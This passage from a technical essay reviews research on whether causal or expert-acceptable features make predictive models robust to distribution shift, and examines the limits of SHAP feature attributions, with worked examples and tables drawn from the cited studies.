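Newsgroup headers don't appear on ordinary web pages, so the features that an expert would distrust were also the ones that stopped being predictive, as in the paper's simulated experiment. The pneumonia model that relied on hospital tokens failed in a similar way. If the researchers had tested both classifiers on the following month's newsgroup messages, the headers might well have stayed predictive and kept the original classifier ahead. To find out how often a change of setting weakens exactly the features that an expert would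 reject, researchers need datasets where nobody chose the spurious features in advance.

### Causal features against all features

Researchers have mostly studied this question in terms of causes. Suppose smoking, education and a few other things determine a person's risk of diabetes, and do so in the same way everywhere. A new city may have more smokers, but a smoker with a given education has the same risk there as in the old one. A model that has learned this relationship should therefore carry over to the new city. In symbols, the parameters of the causal model are

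θ_causal = argmin_θ sup_Q E_Q[ loss(Y, f_θ(X)) ],

where f_θ is a model with parameters θ, X stands for the features and Y for the outcome. Q ranges over all the populations one could get by changing the features while leaving the mechanism that produces Y alone. In words, the causal model has the smallest error in the worst of these populations.

The guarantee holds only if the dataset contains all the direct causes of the outcome and their effect on the outcome stays the same. It also covers only the worst case. After a mild change, a model that also uses other features may have a much smaller error than one that uses only the direct causes.

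In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested whether causal features help in practice, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each dataset is divided into domains, such as groups of people or places, so researchers can train a model in some domains and test it in another. Nastl and Hardt consulted published research, government sources and a medical practitioner to sort each dataset's features by their relation to the outcome.

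For diabetes, they labelled four of the 25 features as causal: education, former smoking, sex and marital status. A wider set of 17 "arguably causal" features added some, such as obesity, diet and exercise, that may both affect diabetes and be affected by it, since people often change their habits after a diagnosis. Six features, including high blood pressure and heart disease, were anti-causal, meaning that diabetes affects them rather than the reverse.

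Models that used all the available features had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains in all 16 tasks, allowing for error bars. In seven tasks, their accuracy also dropped significantly less than the causal models' did. The causal models had the smaller drop in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, because they predicted the more common outcome for every patient.

This does not refute the third premise, because an acceptable factor need not be a causal feature. A doctor who diagnoses flu from sneezing is using an effect of the disease, and no colleague would object. The causal sets were also often very small. In the hospital mortality data, Nastl and Hardt labelled five of the 7,491 features as causal. In seven of the 16 tasks, the causal models often did little more than predict the majority answer, so their poor results partly reflect how little information they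 had.

The arguably causal set is probably closer to what a reviewer would accept, so comparing it with the full set is a fairer test of the premise. Models using all the features were at least as accurate in every task, again allowing for error bars. If features without a plausible causal role were generally the fragile ones, leaving them out should have made the drop in accuracy smaller, but the two sets' drops were indistinguishable in 15 of the 16 tasks.

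Adding anti-causal features to the causal features improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks that had anti-causal features. This happened even though the anti-causal features on their own predicted no better than a constant answer in the original domains in all five tasks, and did extremely badly in the new domain in two of them.

Some of these labels are bound to be wrong, so Nastl and Hardt also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. Only a few did significantly better than the full set in new domains, all of them in the task of predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly. Those subsets all left out the skill that the question tested, such as rounding. A teacher would accept that skill as a reason for the prediction, and Nastl and Hardt consider it one of the clearest causes in their study. They could not explain why leaving it out helped.

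Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, compared the same three kinds of feature set on eight tabular datasets. These are their average accuracies for XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, and for a standard neural network:

| Method and features | Original domains | New domains | Drop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost, causal | 81.24% | 69.92% | 11.32 points |
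| XGBoost, arguably causal | 84.84% | 76.72% | 8.12 points |
| XGBoost, all | 85.22% | 77.00% | 8.22 points |
| Neural network, causal | 80.51% | 69.70% | 10.81 points |
| Neural network, arguably causal | 81.93% | 73.84% | 8.09 points |
| Neural network, all | 83.64% | 73.29% | 10.35 points |

The less plausible features made almost no difference to XGBoost's performance in new domains. Leaving them out of the neural network lowered its performance by 1.71 points in the original domains and raised it by 0.55 points in the new ones. This matches the newsgroup pattern, but the effect is so small that it might be noise. XGBoost with all the features was still the most accurate in new domains, so a developer choosing among these six models would do best to ignore which features looked acceptable.

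All of this evidence comes from tables of personal data such as age, income and medical history. Nastl and Hardt mention promising results for causal methods on photographs of wild animals. Image models may well be different, because the backgrounds, tokens and lighting in photographs can change completely from one place to the next, while census questions are much the same everywhere.

### Why the causal features did worse

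Nastl and Hardt think their results are compatible with the theory because its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They point out that social scientists have long known that causes can work differently in different places. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee, but they did much less in California. Class size is an acceptable factor for predicting a pupil's progress, but a model trained in Tennessee would overestimate its effect in California.

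They also suggest a simple reason why using every factor works. Suppose two states contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same record have the same chances in both. Then the best prediction for a given record is the same in both states, regardless of which entries in the record are causes. A model that gets close to the best prediction for every record in one state will also predict well in the other.

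Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined the three datasets where the causal features had done worst. They looked for concept shift, a change in how the features relate to the outcome from one domain to another. Many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had called causal or arguably causal showed the most shift, including place of birth and race in the income data, while many non-causal features showed hardly any. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either some features are mislabeled or hidden variables distort the relationships, so the comparison doesn't test what the theory predicts.

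They add a small simulation to show when causal features do win. The outcome is

y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the feature they call causal, r is a group of features they call non-causal, and s sets how r relates to the outcome. (The labels are a little odd, since r goes into the formula for y just as x does.) They trained linear models with s = 1. If s stayed at 1 in the test data, the model with all the features won, and if s changed to −1, so that every relationship with r reversed, the model with x alone won.

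To compare the models at intermediate values of s, suppose the features are independent, the noise and each feature in r have a variance of 1, and there is plenty of training data. Write B for the sum of the squared coefficients in b. The average squared error is then 1 + (1 − s)²B with all the features and 1 + s²B with x alone. These are equal at s = ½, so in this set-up, leaving out the non-causal features reduces the error at a new site only if they lose more than half their strength there.

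Reddy and colleagues blame hidden confounders, which are variables missing from the data that affect both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household income (a feature) and who receives food stamps (the outcome). In one of their simulations, the outcome rose with a feature in every environment, but a regression on the pooled data gave a negative slope because the hidden variable differed between environments. Adding summaries of each environment to the regression, such as the feature's mean there, corrected the sign. Adding another feature that carried information about the hidden variable improved the predictions further, although that feature was neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome.

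A feature with no causal role can help because it stands in for a cause that nobody recorded. In their 2026 conference slides for *When Shifts Happen*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues say that non-causal features help a model approximate an invariant relationship. Their evidence that this happens in the real datasets is weaker than their evidence from the simulation. They infer hidden confounding because several kinds of shift occur together, but other changes could also produce that pattern. They asked GPT-4o to suggest what the confounders might be.

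Both explanations for why the experts' causal features did worse give a reviewer little reason to trust a model just because its features seem causal. If Machlanski and colleagues are right that some features were mislabeled, careful people who consulted the literature still put unstable features on the causal list. If the labels were right and confounders were to blame, identifying causes correctly was not enough, because the dataset left out some confounders.

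### When a non-causal feature is a stable predictor

Some non-causal features stay reliable in a new place, and the condition for this is simple to state. Call the old population P and the new one Q. A set of features I is invariant if

P(Y | X_I) = Q(Y | X_I),

which means that people with the same values of those features have the same chances of each outcome in both populations. The condition does not mention causes. Night-time brightness, for example, will go on predicting the tide until somebody installs street lights.

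*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with skin cancer. Its model has two causes of the disease, X₁ and X₂, and two symptoms, X₃ and X₄. Disease severity is Y = X₁ + X₂ + U, where U stands for everything not in the data. Each symptom equals Y plus its own noise. Both causes and all the noise terms have a variance of 1.

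Someone who knows only the causes can predict X₁ + X₂ but not U, so the average squared error is 1. Subtracting X₁ + X₂ from a symptom gives a noisy reading of U. Half of that reading is the best linear estimate of U, and using it cuts the error to ½. With both symptoms, the best estimate is a third of the sum of the two readings, and the error is ⅓.

Now suppose the model moves to a population with a different range of skin tones, which raises one symptom, X₃, by t for everyone regardless of disease. The causes also become more common, but this does no harm, because their effect on Y stays the same. The other symptom, X₄, still relates to the disease as before. A model that uses both symptoms now overestimates U by t/3, which adds t²/9 to its error:

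| Features used | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Causes and both symptoms | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model that uses only causes is fully stable, but adding the stable symptom halves its error at every size of shift. The model that uses the causes and both symptoms is the best of the three until t reaches about 1.22, and it stays better than the causes-only model until t is about 2.45. A reviewer who insisted on causes would therefore reject the better of these two models unless the shift was large. A dermatologist would probably accept both symptoms as grounds for a diagnosis, yet at t = 3 the model that uses both would be the worst of the three.

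The stable symptom is not stable in every population either. If X₄ were higher by t in another population instead, the second model's error would be ½ + t²/4, which is 2.75 for t = 3. Whether a symptom is safe to use depends on where the model will be used, so it can't be determined from the symptom or the model alone.

Kostin and colleagues point out that no amount of data from the old population can show whether a set of features will be invariant in a new one. That requires knowing how the two populations differ or collecting labelled cases from the new one. For linear regression, they prove that the number of labelled cases needed to choose between two candidate models grows in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between the models' average errors on the new population. With too few cases, no procedure can reliably exploit the better model. The candidates are usually harder to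 tell apart when the shift between populations is small, though a wrong choice then adds less error.

They also say that methods restricted to invariant features often do worse on realistic benchmarks than ordinary training on the pooled data. They say this is because the invariant features usually can't be identified from the available data, and may predict poorly even when they can.

### What removing a spurious feature can cost

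A developer who finds a spurious feature in an explanation will often want to delete it and retrain the model. This worked in the newsgroup experiment. But Khani and Liang (2020) showed in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deleting a spurious feature can make a model less accurate, even when the remaining features contain everything needed to predict the outcome.

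Their theory concerns models with more features than training examples, where many rules fit the data perfectly. They assume that training finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. In their simplest example, two core features determine the outcome exactly, y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. A spurious feature, s = z₁ + αz₂, combines the same two features, so it adds no information. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2.

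Without the spurious feature, the smallest weights that fit the training data are 2 for z₁ and 0 for z₂, because z₂ never varies in that data. With the spurious feature s, the model can fit the same data with a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, which reduces the sum of squared weights from 4 to 2. But s = z₁ + αz₂, so the prediction z₁ + s equals 2z₁ + αz₂. This gives z₂ a weight of α, even though the training data contains no evidence about its effect.

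If α is 2, this guess is exactly right, and removing the spurious feature s only makes the model less accurate. If α is −2, the guess has the wrong sign, and removing s helps. The model with s is more accurate whenever α is between 0 and 4, but the training data don't show whether α is in that range.

A slightly larger example shows that deleting a spurious feature can help some people while hurting others. Suppose the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and the only training example again has just z₁ present. The model with s gives z₂ its correct weight of 2 but gives z₃ a weight of −2. The model without s gives both a weight of 0. Deleting s therefore makes predictions worse for people who differ mainly in z₂ and better for people who differ mainly in z₃.

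Khani and Liang also prove that deleting the spurious feature can raise the error even when the data are balanced, with the feature equally common for every outcome in both training and use. The effect depends on how the core features vary in the two datasets, and an explanation that lists the spurious feature's weight doesn't show this.

The theory is for linear models, but similar effects appeared in neural networks. One network predicted from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with earrings as the spurious feature. Another detected toxic comments, with words for social identities, such as "gay", as the spurious features. Removing the spurious features lowered average accuracy, but the effect varied by group, with some gaining as much as 30% and others losing 7%.

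Leaving the spurious features in can still be risky. In the theory, s keeps its relationship to the core features in the test data, and is spurious only because it is not one of the features that determine the outcome. When Khani and Liang changed only the spurious feature at test time, the full models' accuracy fell substantially. A developer who expects such changes has a good reason to remove the feature and accept lower average accuracy, but removing it only because earrings seem an embarrassing reason to predict lipstick may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

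Removing one bad reason can also make a model rely more on another. In one of their examples, a model has one usable core feature and two spurious ones, each equal to 1 in the single training case, where the outcome is 2. The smallest weights that fit are ⅔ for each feature. If one spurious feature is removed, the weights on the other two rise to 1, so the remaining spurious feature has 50% more influence on the prediction. The same thing happened with the celebrity photographs, where removing hair colour made the network less robust to changes in earrings. A reviewer who asked for hair colour to be removed, and then checked the new explanations only for hair colour, would have been satisfied with the model without noticing this loss of robustness.

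A developer with many unlabeled examples can sometimes remove a spurious feature without losing much average accuracy. Khani and Liang combined the model without the spurious feature with robust self-training, which uses such examples. The result had about the same average accuracy as the full model and did not depend on the spurious feature. So the loss of accuracy comes from having too little data to learn the core features.

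### Training a model to have better reasons

If acceptable factors make models hold up better, forcing a model to use them should improve its accuracy on new data. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tried this in *Right for the Right Reasons* by including the model's explanation in its training objective. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the prediction changes when each input changes slightly.

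An annotator marks the inputs that ought not to matter. Write Aₙd = 1 if input d should be irrelevant in example n, and 0 otherwise. Training then minimises

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σd ( Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ )² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ².

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where yₙₖ is 1 if example n belongs to class k and ŷₙₖ is the model's probability for that class. The λ₁ term is new, and it grows when the prediction is sensitive to an input the annotator has marked. The last term is a standard penalty on large parameters. Ross and colleagues usually set λ₁ to 1,000, which made the penalties for wrong answers and wrong reasons similar in size. They penalised the use of marked inputs instead of deleting them because annotators make mistakes, and the model can still use a penalised input if accurate prediction requires it.

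They first tried it on tiny coloured images that could be classified equally well by whether all four corners were the same colour or by whether the three middle pixels in the top row were all different colours. With ordinary training, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they penalised the network for relying on the corners, it learned the top-row rule instead. This took annotations on about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, but 50 annotated images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

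Neither of those rules is spurious, so the experiment shows that a penalty can change a model's reasons but not that the change is worth making. Two other datasets had a planted shortcut. In one, Decoy MNIST, the researchers added a grey square to a corner of each picture of a handwritten digit. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network that scored 96% on ordinary test pictures scored 99.6% on the decoy training pictures and 55% on the decoy test pictures. Ross and colleagues report that penalising the network's reliance on the squares overcame the problem.

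The other dataset joined measurements of breast tumours to measurements of iris flowers, so that the species of flower revealed the diagnosis. The network averaged 92% on held-out cases, but 81% when the researchers removed the four flower measurements from the test data. Penalising the flower measurements in training also avoided this dependence. LIME did not reveal the dependence. It identified only one important feature, a tumour measurement, so a doctor reading that explanation would have seen nothing wrong.

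These gains are real, but they come from the same kind of design as the newsgroup test. The researchers planted the shortcut, told the training procedure where it was, and then made it fail in the test data. They also define a model as "right for the right reasons" only if its rules both generalise well and agree with expert knowledge. That is a reasonable goal, but the definition combines the two properties whose connection is in doubt. A model whose rules agreed with expert knowledge but failed at another hospital would not count as having the right reasons.

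A better-looking explanation is also weaker evidence after this kind of training than before, because the model was trained to produce it. A gradient of zero means only that a tiny change in the input wouldn't change the prediction. The squares in Decoy MNIST come in ten shades, 25 brightness levels apart. A network whose output jumped halfway between one shade and the next could have a gradient of zero at every training picture and still use the square's shade to predict the digit. Its accuracy on pictures with randomly shaded squares would reveal this.

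In most real projects, nobody can mark the shortcut in advance. For these cases, Ross and colleagues suggest training a series of models. They penalise each new model for relying on the inputs that earlier models relied on most, and continue until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. On the coloured images, the first network used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had noisy explanations and low accuracy, because there was no other rule to find. An expert can then choose the accurate model with the best reasons.

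This gives her a choice, which a single model with a single explanation does not. But on the coloured images she would have no basis for choosing, since both rules fit every picture equally well. Preferring the corners or the top row would help only if later pictures broke one rule and kept the other, and she would need to know something about those pictures to tell which rule would hold.

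## What can a SHAP value prove about what a model depends on?

A reviewer can't conclude from a SHAP value of zero alone that a hospital tag doesn't affect the prediction. Nor can she conclude from a large positive value alone that a higher blood pressure reading would raise the predicted risk. This is true even if the software computes SHAP exactly and the features are independent, so that interventional and conditional SHAP agree.

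### Two models with one feature

If a model has only one feature, completeness leaves nothing to divide, and the SHAP value is the output minus the average output over the baseline:

φ(x) = *f*(x) − E[*f*(X)].

Suppose the model is *f*(x) = x² and the baseline is uniform between −1 and 1, so the average output is ⅓. At x = 1/√3 (about 0.58), the output is also ⅓, so the SHAP value is 0, even though the output is rising there by about 1.15 per unit of x. At x = −0.9, the SHAP value is 0.48, although raising x would lower the output.

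Now suppose the model outputs 0 when x is below zero and 1 otherwise. The average output is 0.5, so the SHAP value at x = 0.5 is 0.5. Moving x by 0.4 in either direction from there would not change the output.

These SHAP values correctly measure how far each output is from the average. But that average depends on the model's outputs on other inputs, so the reviewer can't use the values to determine what would happen if the input changed a little.

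### The reviewer's question as a hypothesis test

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The paper considers a user who has the attribution for one case and wants to know how the model behaves near that case. She might ask whether the output changes at all when a suspect feature changes, such as a watermark on an X-ray, or whether raising a feature, such as a loan applicant's credit score, would raise the output.

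They treat each question as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the output doesn't respond to the watermark near this case, and the alternative is that it responds by at least some amount ε. The user's test is any rule **h** that takes the attribution and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. For example, she might reject it whenever the absolute SHAP value is above 0.1.

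A good test has high specificity, meaning that it seldom rejects a true null hypothesis, and high sensitivity, meaning that it usually rejects a false one. Write Φ(*f*) for the attribution of model *f* at the case in question, F₀ for the set of models that fit the null hypothesis, and F₁ for the set that fit the alternative. Then

Spec = inf over *f* in F₀ of [ 1 − **h**(Φ(*f*)) ],

Sens = inf over *f* in F₁ of **h**(Φ(*f*)),

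where "inf" is, in effect, the minimum. Each quantity therefore describes the model on which the test does worst. Ordinary statistical tests have to meet the same standard, since a 5% error rate has to hold whatever the true state of affairs is, as long as the null hypothesis is true.

If someone guesses without using the attribution, their specificity and sensitivity add up to 1. Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, for example, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. A useful test needs a sum greater than 1.

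### The theorem and its assumptions

The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both meet these conditions. Integrated Gradients, which is popular for neural networks, adds up the model's gradients along a straight path from a baseline input to the case being explained.

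The first of two assumptions is that the feature can vary continuously around the case and that some of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. If the baseline is the training data, one training example outside the neighbourhood is enough. The second is that the class of possible models can combine any behaviour inside the neighbourhood with straight-line behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size built from ReLU units, a standard component, can do this. Linear models can't, because their slope is the same everywhere.

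Under these assumptions, every test based on the attribution satisfies

Spec ≤ 1 − Sens.

The two numbers can never add up to more than 1, so no way of reading the SHAP values for one case is guaranteed to beat guessing.

### Why one attribution fits many models

The proof rests on the fact that a model's behaviour near a case does not determine its attribution there. Take the uniform baseline again and a user who asks about the neighbourhood from −0.2 to 0.2 around x = 0. Let the model have slope s everywhere up to x = 0.2 and slope t beyond that, with an output of 0 at x = 0. Its average output is 0.16(t − s), so its SHAP value at x = 0 is

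φ(0) = 0.16 (s − t).

For any local slope s, there is a slope t that produces whatever SHAP value one likes:

| Near x = 0 | Slope s | Slope t beyond 0.2 | SHAP value at x = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rising | 1 | −5.25 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | −6.25 | 1 |
| Falling | −1 | −7.25 | 1 |
| Flat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flat | 0 | 6.25 | −1 |

The first three models have the same SHAP value, although near the case one rises, one is flat and one falls. The three flat models are identical throughout the neighbourhood but have SHAP values of 1, 0 and −1.

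Bilodeau and colleagues do this for any number of features by adding one such function per feature. They can treat the features separately because of linearity, and each attribution must then equal the corresponding function's output minus its average because of completeness.

The theorem holds because some model in F₀ and some model in F₁ have the same attribution. The user's rule depends only on the attribution, so it rejects the null hypothesis with the same probability for both. If that probability is 0.3, the rule's specificity is at most 0.7 and its sensitivity is at most 0.3.

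Any summary of a complicated model also fits some other models. By the theorem, when the summary is a complete and linear attribution, those models can differ in exactly what the user is asking about.

The gradient avoids this problem for very small changes, because it depends only on the model's behaviour at the case itself. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a test based on the gradient has perfect specificity and sensitivity if the neighbourhood is small enough. But the gradient can miss larger changes, such as the step model's drop from 1 to 0.

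### Does this happen with trained networks?

Training on real data might never produce networks like the models in the proof. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues used five tabular datasets, on wine origin, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli*, and the age of abalone. They also used three standard image datasets of handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

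To find out how a network behaved near an example, they made 20 copies of the example and changed one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They checked whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up than when it went down, and whether the output varied enough to put the feature in roughly the most sensitive fifth. They then compared both results with the attributions. For images, they treated each pixel as a feature and sampled ten.

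SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On tabular data, three methods that look only at the neighbourhood of the example sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the example) and a version of LIME. They also failed in many cases, and on images every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the local methods did better on tabular data because networks trained on it can be quite simple.

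Bilodeau and colleagues used a crude test for direction, however. They took a high SHAP value as a sign that raising the feature raises the output, which is wrong for many cases even in a linear model. If *f*(x) = 2x and the average of x is 0, someone with x = −0.5 has a SHAP value of −1, although raising x would raise the output. With half the cases below the average, this test would do no better than chance on a model that SHAP describes perfectly. Dividing the SHAP value by the difference between x and its average would recover the slope of 2. The researchers cite published work that uses the same interpretation they tested, so the experiment is fair to common practice. But it doesn't show how well a more careful reader would do on trained networks.

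This objection is weaker against the results on sensitivity to a feature, where the test ignored the sign. In a linear model, a larger absolute SHAP value does tend to go with a larger coefficient. The sensitivity results are more worrying for a reviewer looking for spurious features, because she too is likely to ignore features with small values.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst model in a rich class, and a test can fail on some models while working well on most. Bilodeau and colleagues have one result about averages, for the family *f*(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline has an average of zero and an average of xⁿ between ½ and 1, the SHAP value at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope for between a quarter and a half of these models. With n = 2 and a baseline split evenly between −0.8 and 0.8, for example,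 the slope at x = 1 is positive when a is above 0.5, but the SHAP value is positive only when a is above about 2.78, so the signs disagree about 31% of the time. Failures therefore need not be rare, but the family is very small, and people don't choose models in practice by drawing a at random.

It also concerns behaviour near one input, while a reviewer often cares about larger changes. If the step model's feature were a suspicious laboratory code, the flat stretch around x = 0.5 would do little to reassure her, and the SHAP value of 0.5 would be a useful warning, because the output depends only on the code.

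The theorem also doesn't cover a reviewer who looks at SHAP values for many cases together. In a model with one feature, SHAP differs from the output only by a constant, so a plot of SHAP values against x has the same shape as the model. For the step model, the plot would be −0.5 for x below zero and 0.5 for x above zero, so the reviewer could see where the jump is. With many interacting features, a plot is harder to read, but it still contains information that a single explanation lacks.

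Finally, the proof covers only interventional SHAP. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for conditional SHAP but leave them to future work. The proof also requires features that can take more than a few values, which excludes yes-or-no features such as whether the technician used a portable scanner. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover Bilodeau and colleagues' own motivating example, where each feature is whether a cancer trial applies a particular eligibility criterion. In that example, Liu and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to study the criteria and concluded that those with values close to zero had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of how treatment affects survival.

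### A zero for the feature that decides the prediction

Yes-or-no features can also have a SHAP value of zero and still have an effect. The computer scientist Joao Marques-Silva and his colleagues have argued since 2023, mostly using models small enough to check by hand, that SHAP misleads people. They define importance through logic instead of averages. For a given case, they look for a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. If the guarantee needs every feature in the set, the set is an "abductive explanation". A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation and irrelevant otherwise.

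Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, give an example with two features. Theirs have no names, so call them the scanner type and the opacity. The model produces a risk score:

| Scanner | Opacity | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Portable | Yes | 1 |
| Portable | No | 1 |
| Fixed | Yes | 1.5 |
| Fixed | No | −0.5 |

If a patient has an opacity and the X-ray came from a portable scanner, the score is 1, and it would still be 1 without the opacity. The scanner type alone guarantees this score, so scanner type is relevant and the opacity is irrelevant.

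Suppose all four combinations are equally common. The average score is 0.75. It is 1 among patients with a portable scanner and 1.25 among patients with an opacity. The SHAP values are therefore

- scanner: ½ (1 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1.25) = 0
- opacity: ½ (1.25 − 0.75) + ½ (1 − 1) = 0.25.

The scanner's SHAP value is zero because its two contributions cancel. Learning that the scanner is portable raises the expected score by 0.25 if nothing else is known, and lowers it by 0.25 if the opacity is already known. A reviewer would see all the credit go to the opacity, an acceptable factor, and none to the scanner, a spurious feature, even though the scanner alone determined this patient's score. The two features are independent here, so this problem is different from the one caused by correlation.

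She would be better off looking at all four kinds of patient. The scanner's SHAP value is 0 for both kinds of patient with an opacity, 0.5 for a patient with a portable scanner and no opacity, and −0.5 for one with a fixed scanner and no opacity. The scanner's average absolute SHAP value is therefore 0.25, and the opacity's is 0.5. A ranking based on these averages would show that the model uses the scanner, even though the scanner's value is 0 in two of the four individual explanations.

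Marques-Silva (2026), in the slides for his talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compares two decision trees with three features. Both trees output 1 whenever the first feature is 1, and they differ in only two of their outputs when it is 0. For a case where the first feature is 1, the three features' SHAP values are 0, 0.083 and −0.5 in one tree and 0.278, 0.028 and −0.222 in the other. The most important feature changes from the third to the first, although both trees output 1 for every such case.

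To see how common such results are, he and Huang checked all 65,536 functions of four yes-or-no features. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature got a larger absolute SHAP value than a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature got a value of exactly zero for at least one input. The problem is less common among individual explanations. Irrelevant features outranked relevant ones in at most about a tenth of the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input. Most of the functions are also unlike any model that someone would train. But in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva report that irrelevant features outscored relevant ones on real datasets too, with both exact Shapley values and the SHAP tool's estimates.

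Létoffé and colleagues also describe continuous models with the same fault, so the fault doesn't depend on sudden jumps in the output. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) point out in *The Explanation Game* that SHAP values can also change when a feature's real influence doesn't, which gives a dishonest developer another way to make a model look harmless.

### The proposed repair

Marques-Silva doesn't blame Shapley's theory. In his view the mistake lies in the value function, which averages the model's outputs. Létoffé and colleagues replace it with

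v(S) = 1 if keeping the features in S fixed guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

For models with numerical outputs, the user can set a tolerance within which two outputs count as the same prediction. The scores are still Shapley values, but v is now 1 for a group of features that guarantees the prediction and 0 for any other group. For the patient with an opacity and a portable scanner, only groups containing the scanner guarantee the prediction, so the scanner gets 1 and the opacity gets 0. For a patient with an opacity and a fixed scanner, neither feature alone guarantees the score of 1.5, so each gets ½. Létoffé and colleagues report a proof that a feature's score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

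Checking whether a group of features guarantees a prediction means ruling out every exception, which is impractical for complex models. The tool nuSHAP therefore checks only a sample of inputs, such as the training data, and estimates the Shapley values by random sampling. In July 2026 Marques-Silva described nuSHAP as "still a prototype".

The repaired scores depend heavily on the sample. Suppose every patient with an opacity in the training data had a portable scanner and nobody else did, and the model uses only the scanner. In that sample, knowing the opacity guarantees the prediction just as well as knowing the scanner, so each feature gets a score of ½. The repaired scores, like conditional SHAP, would then fail to distinguish a model that uses the scanner from one that uses the opacity. Adding a single patient with an opacity and a fixed scanner would reduce the opacity's score for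 the other opacity patients from ½ to 0. The scores are this sensitive to a few unusual records because the guarantee is all-or-nothing.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on ten tabular datasets and on MNIST, using an overlap measure that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top three features. The average overlap was 0.84 on the iris flower data and 0.53 and 0.70 on two other small datasets, but only 0.05 on one of the larger ones and 0.00 on MNIST. They conclude that there is essentially no correlation between the two tools, and Marques-Silva describes SHAP's results in his slides as "of very poor quality". The tools do disagree, often completely, but that shows SHAP is at fault only if logical relevance is the right standard, which the comparison can't establish.

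### Replies from defenders of SHAP

One could reply that the critics chose a definition of relevance that SHAP was never meant to satisfy. Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) anticipate this objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* and answer that their definition mirrors one that logicians have studied since the 1990s for reasoning from observations to explanations. That makes the definition respectable, but it may still answer a different question from the one SHAP answers. In the scanner example, SHAP explains why the patient's score is 0.25 above the average, and the opacity does raise scores on average. The critics have a stronger case against how people read the result. Many readers take a SHAP value of zero to mean that the feature made no difference to this prediction, but for this patient, switching to a fixed scanner would have changed the score from 1 to 1.5.

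Christoph Molnar, who wrote a book on interpreting models with SHAP, gives a more general defence in *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* He argues that a method shouldn't be condemned just because it misleads people in some scenarios, since toasters can also do harm in some scenarios, and that it should be judged by whether it does more good than harm. He concedes that measuring this would take a representative sample of real uses, which nobody has. In his experience, SHAP and other methods usually give a coherent picture of a model. He also points out that SHAP recovers linear models exactly, and that for additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, a plot of the SHAP values matches the curves.

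That last point is correct, and it fits the theorem. Linear models are too simple to meet its second assumption, and reading a whole plot uses far more information than the attribution for one case. But people can already read a linear or additive model without SHAP. *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, makes this complaint about attribution methods in general. It argues that researchers can show these methods work in simple settings where nobody needs an explanation, but can guarantee little of use for deep networks with many features.

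Other defenders appeal to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote researchers who acknowledge its limitations but point to its "demonstrated effectiveness", discoveries published in leading journals, and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper by May 2025. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour, and that the most significant conclusions drawn with SHAP should be reassessed. Citations are weak evidence, but a discovery that other scientists have independently confirmed is a success for the method that suggested it. A reviewer deciding whether to trust a model often has no such confirmation.

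Some researchers suggest that domain experts check SHAP's results. Létoffé and colleagues call this error-prone for complex models. The check is also circular if the expert is using those results to judge the model. She would accept the SHAP values because they show medically sensible factors, and then accept the model for the same reason.

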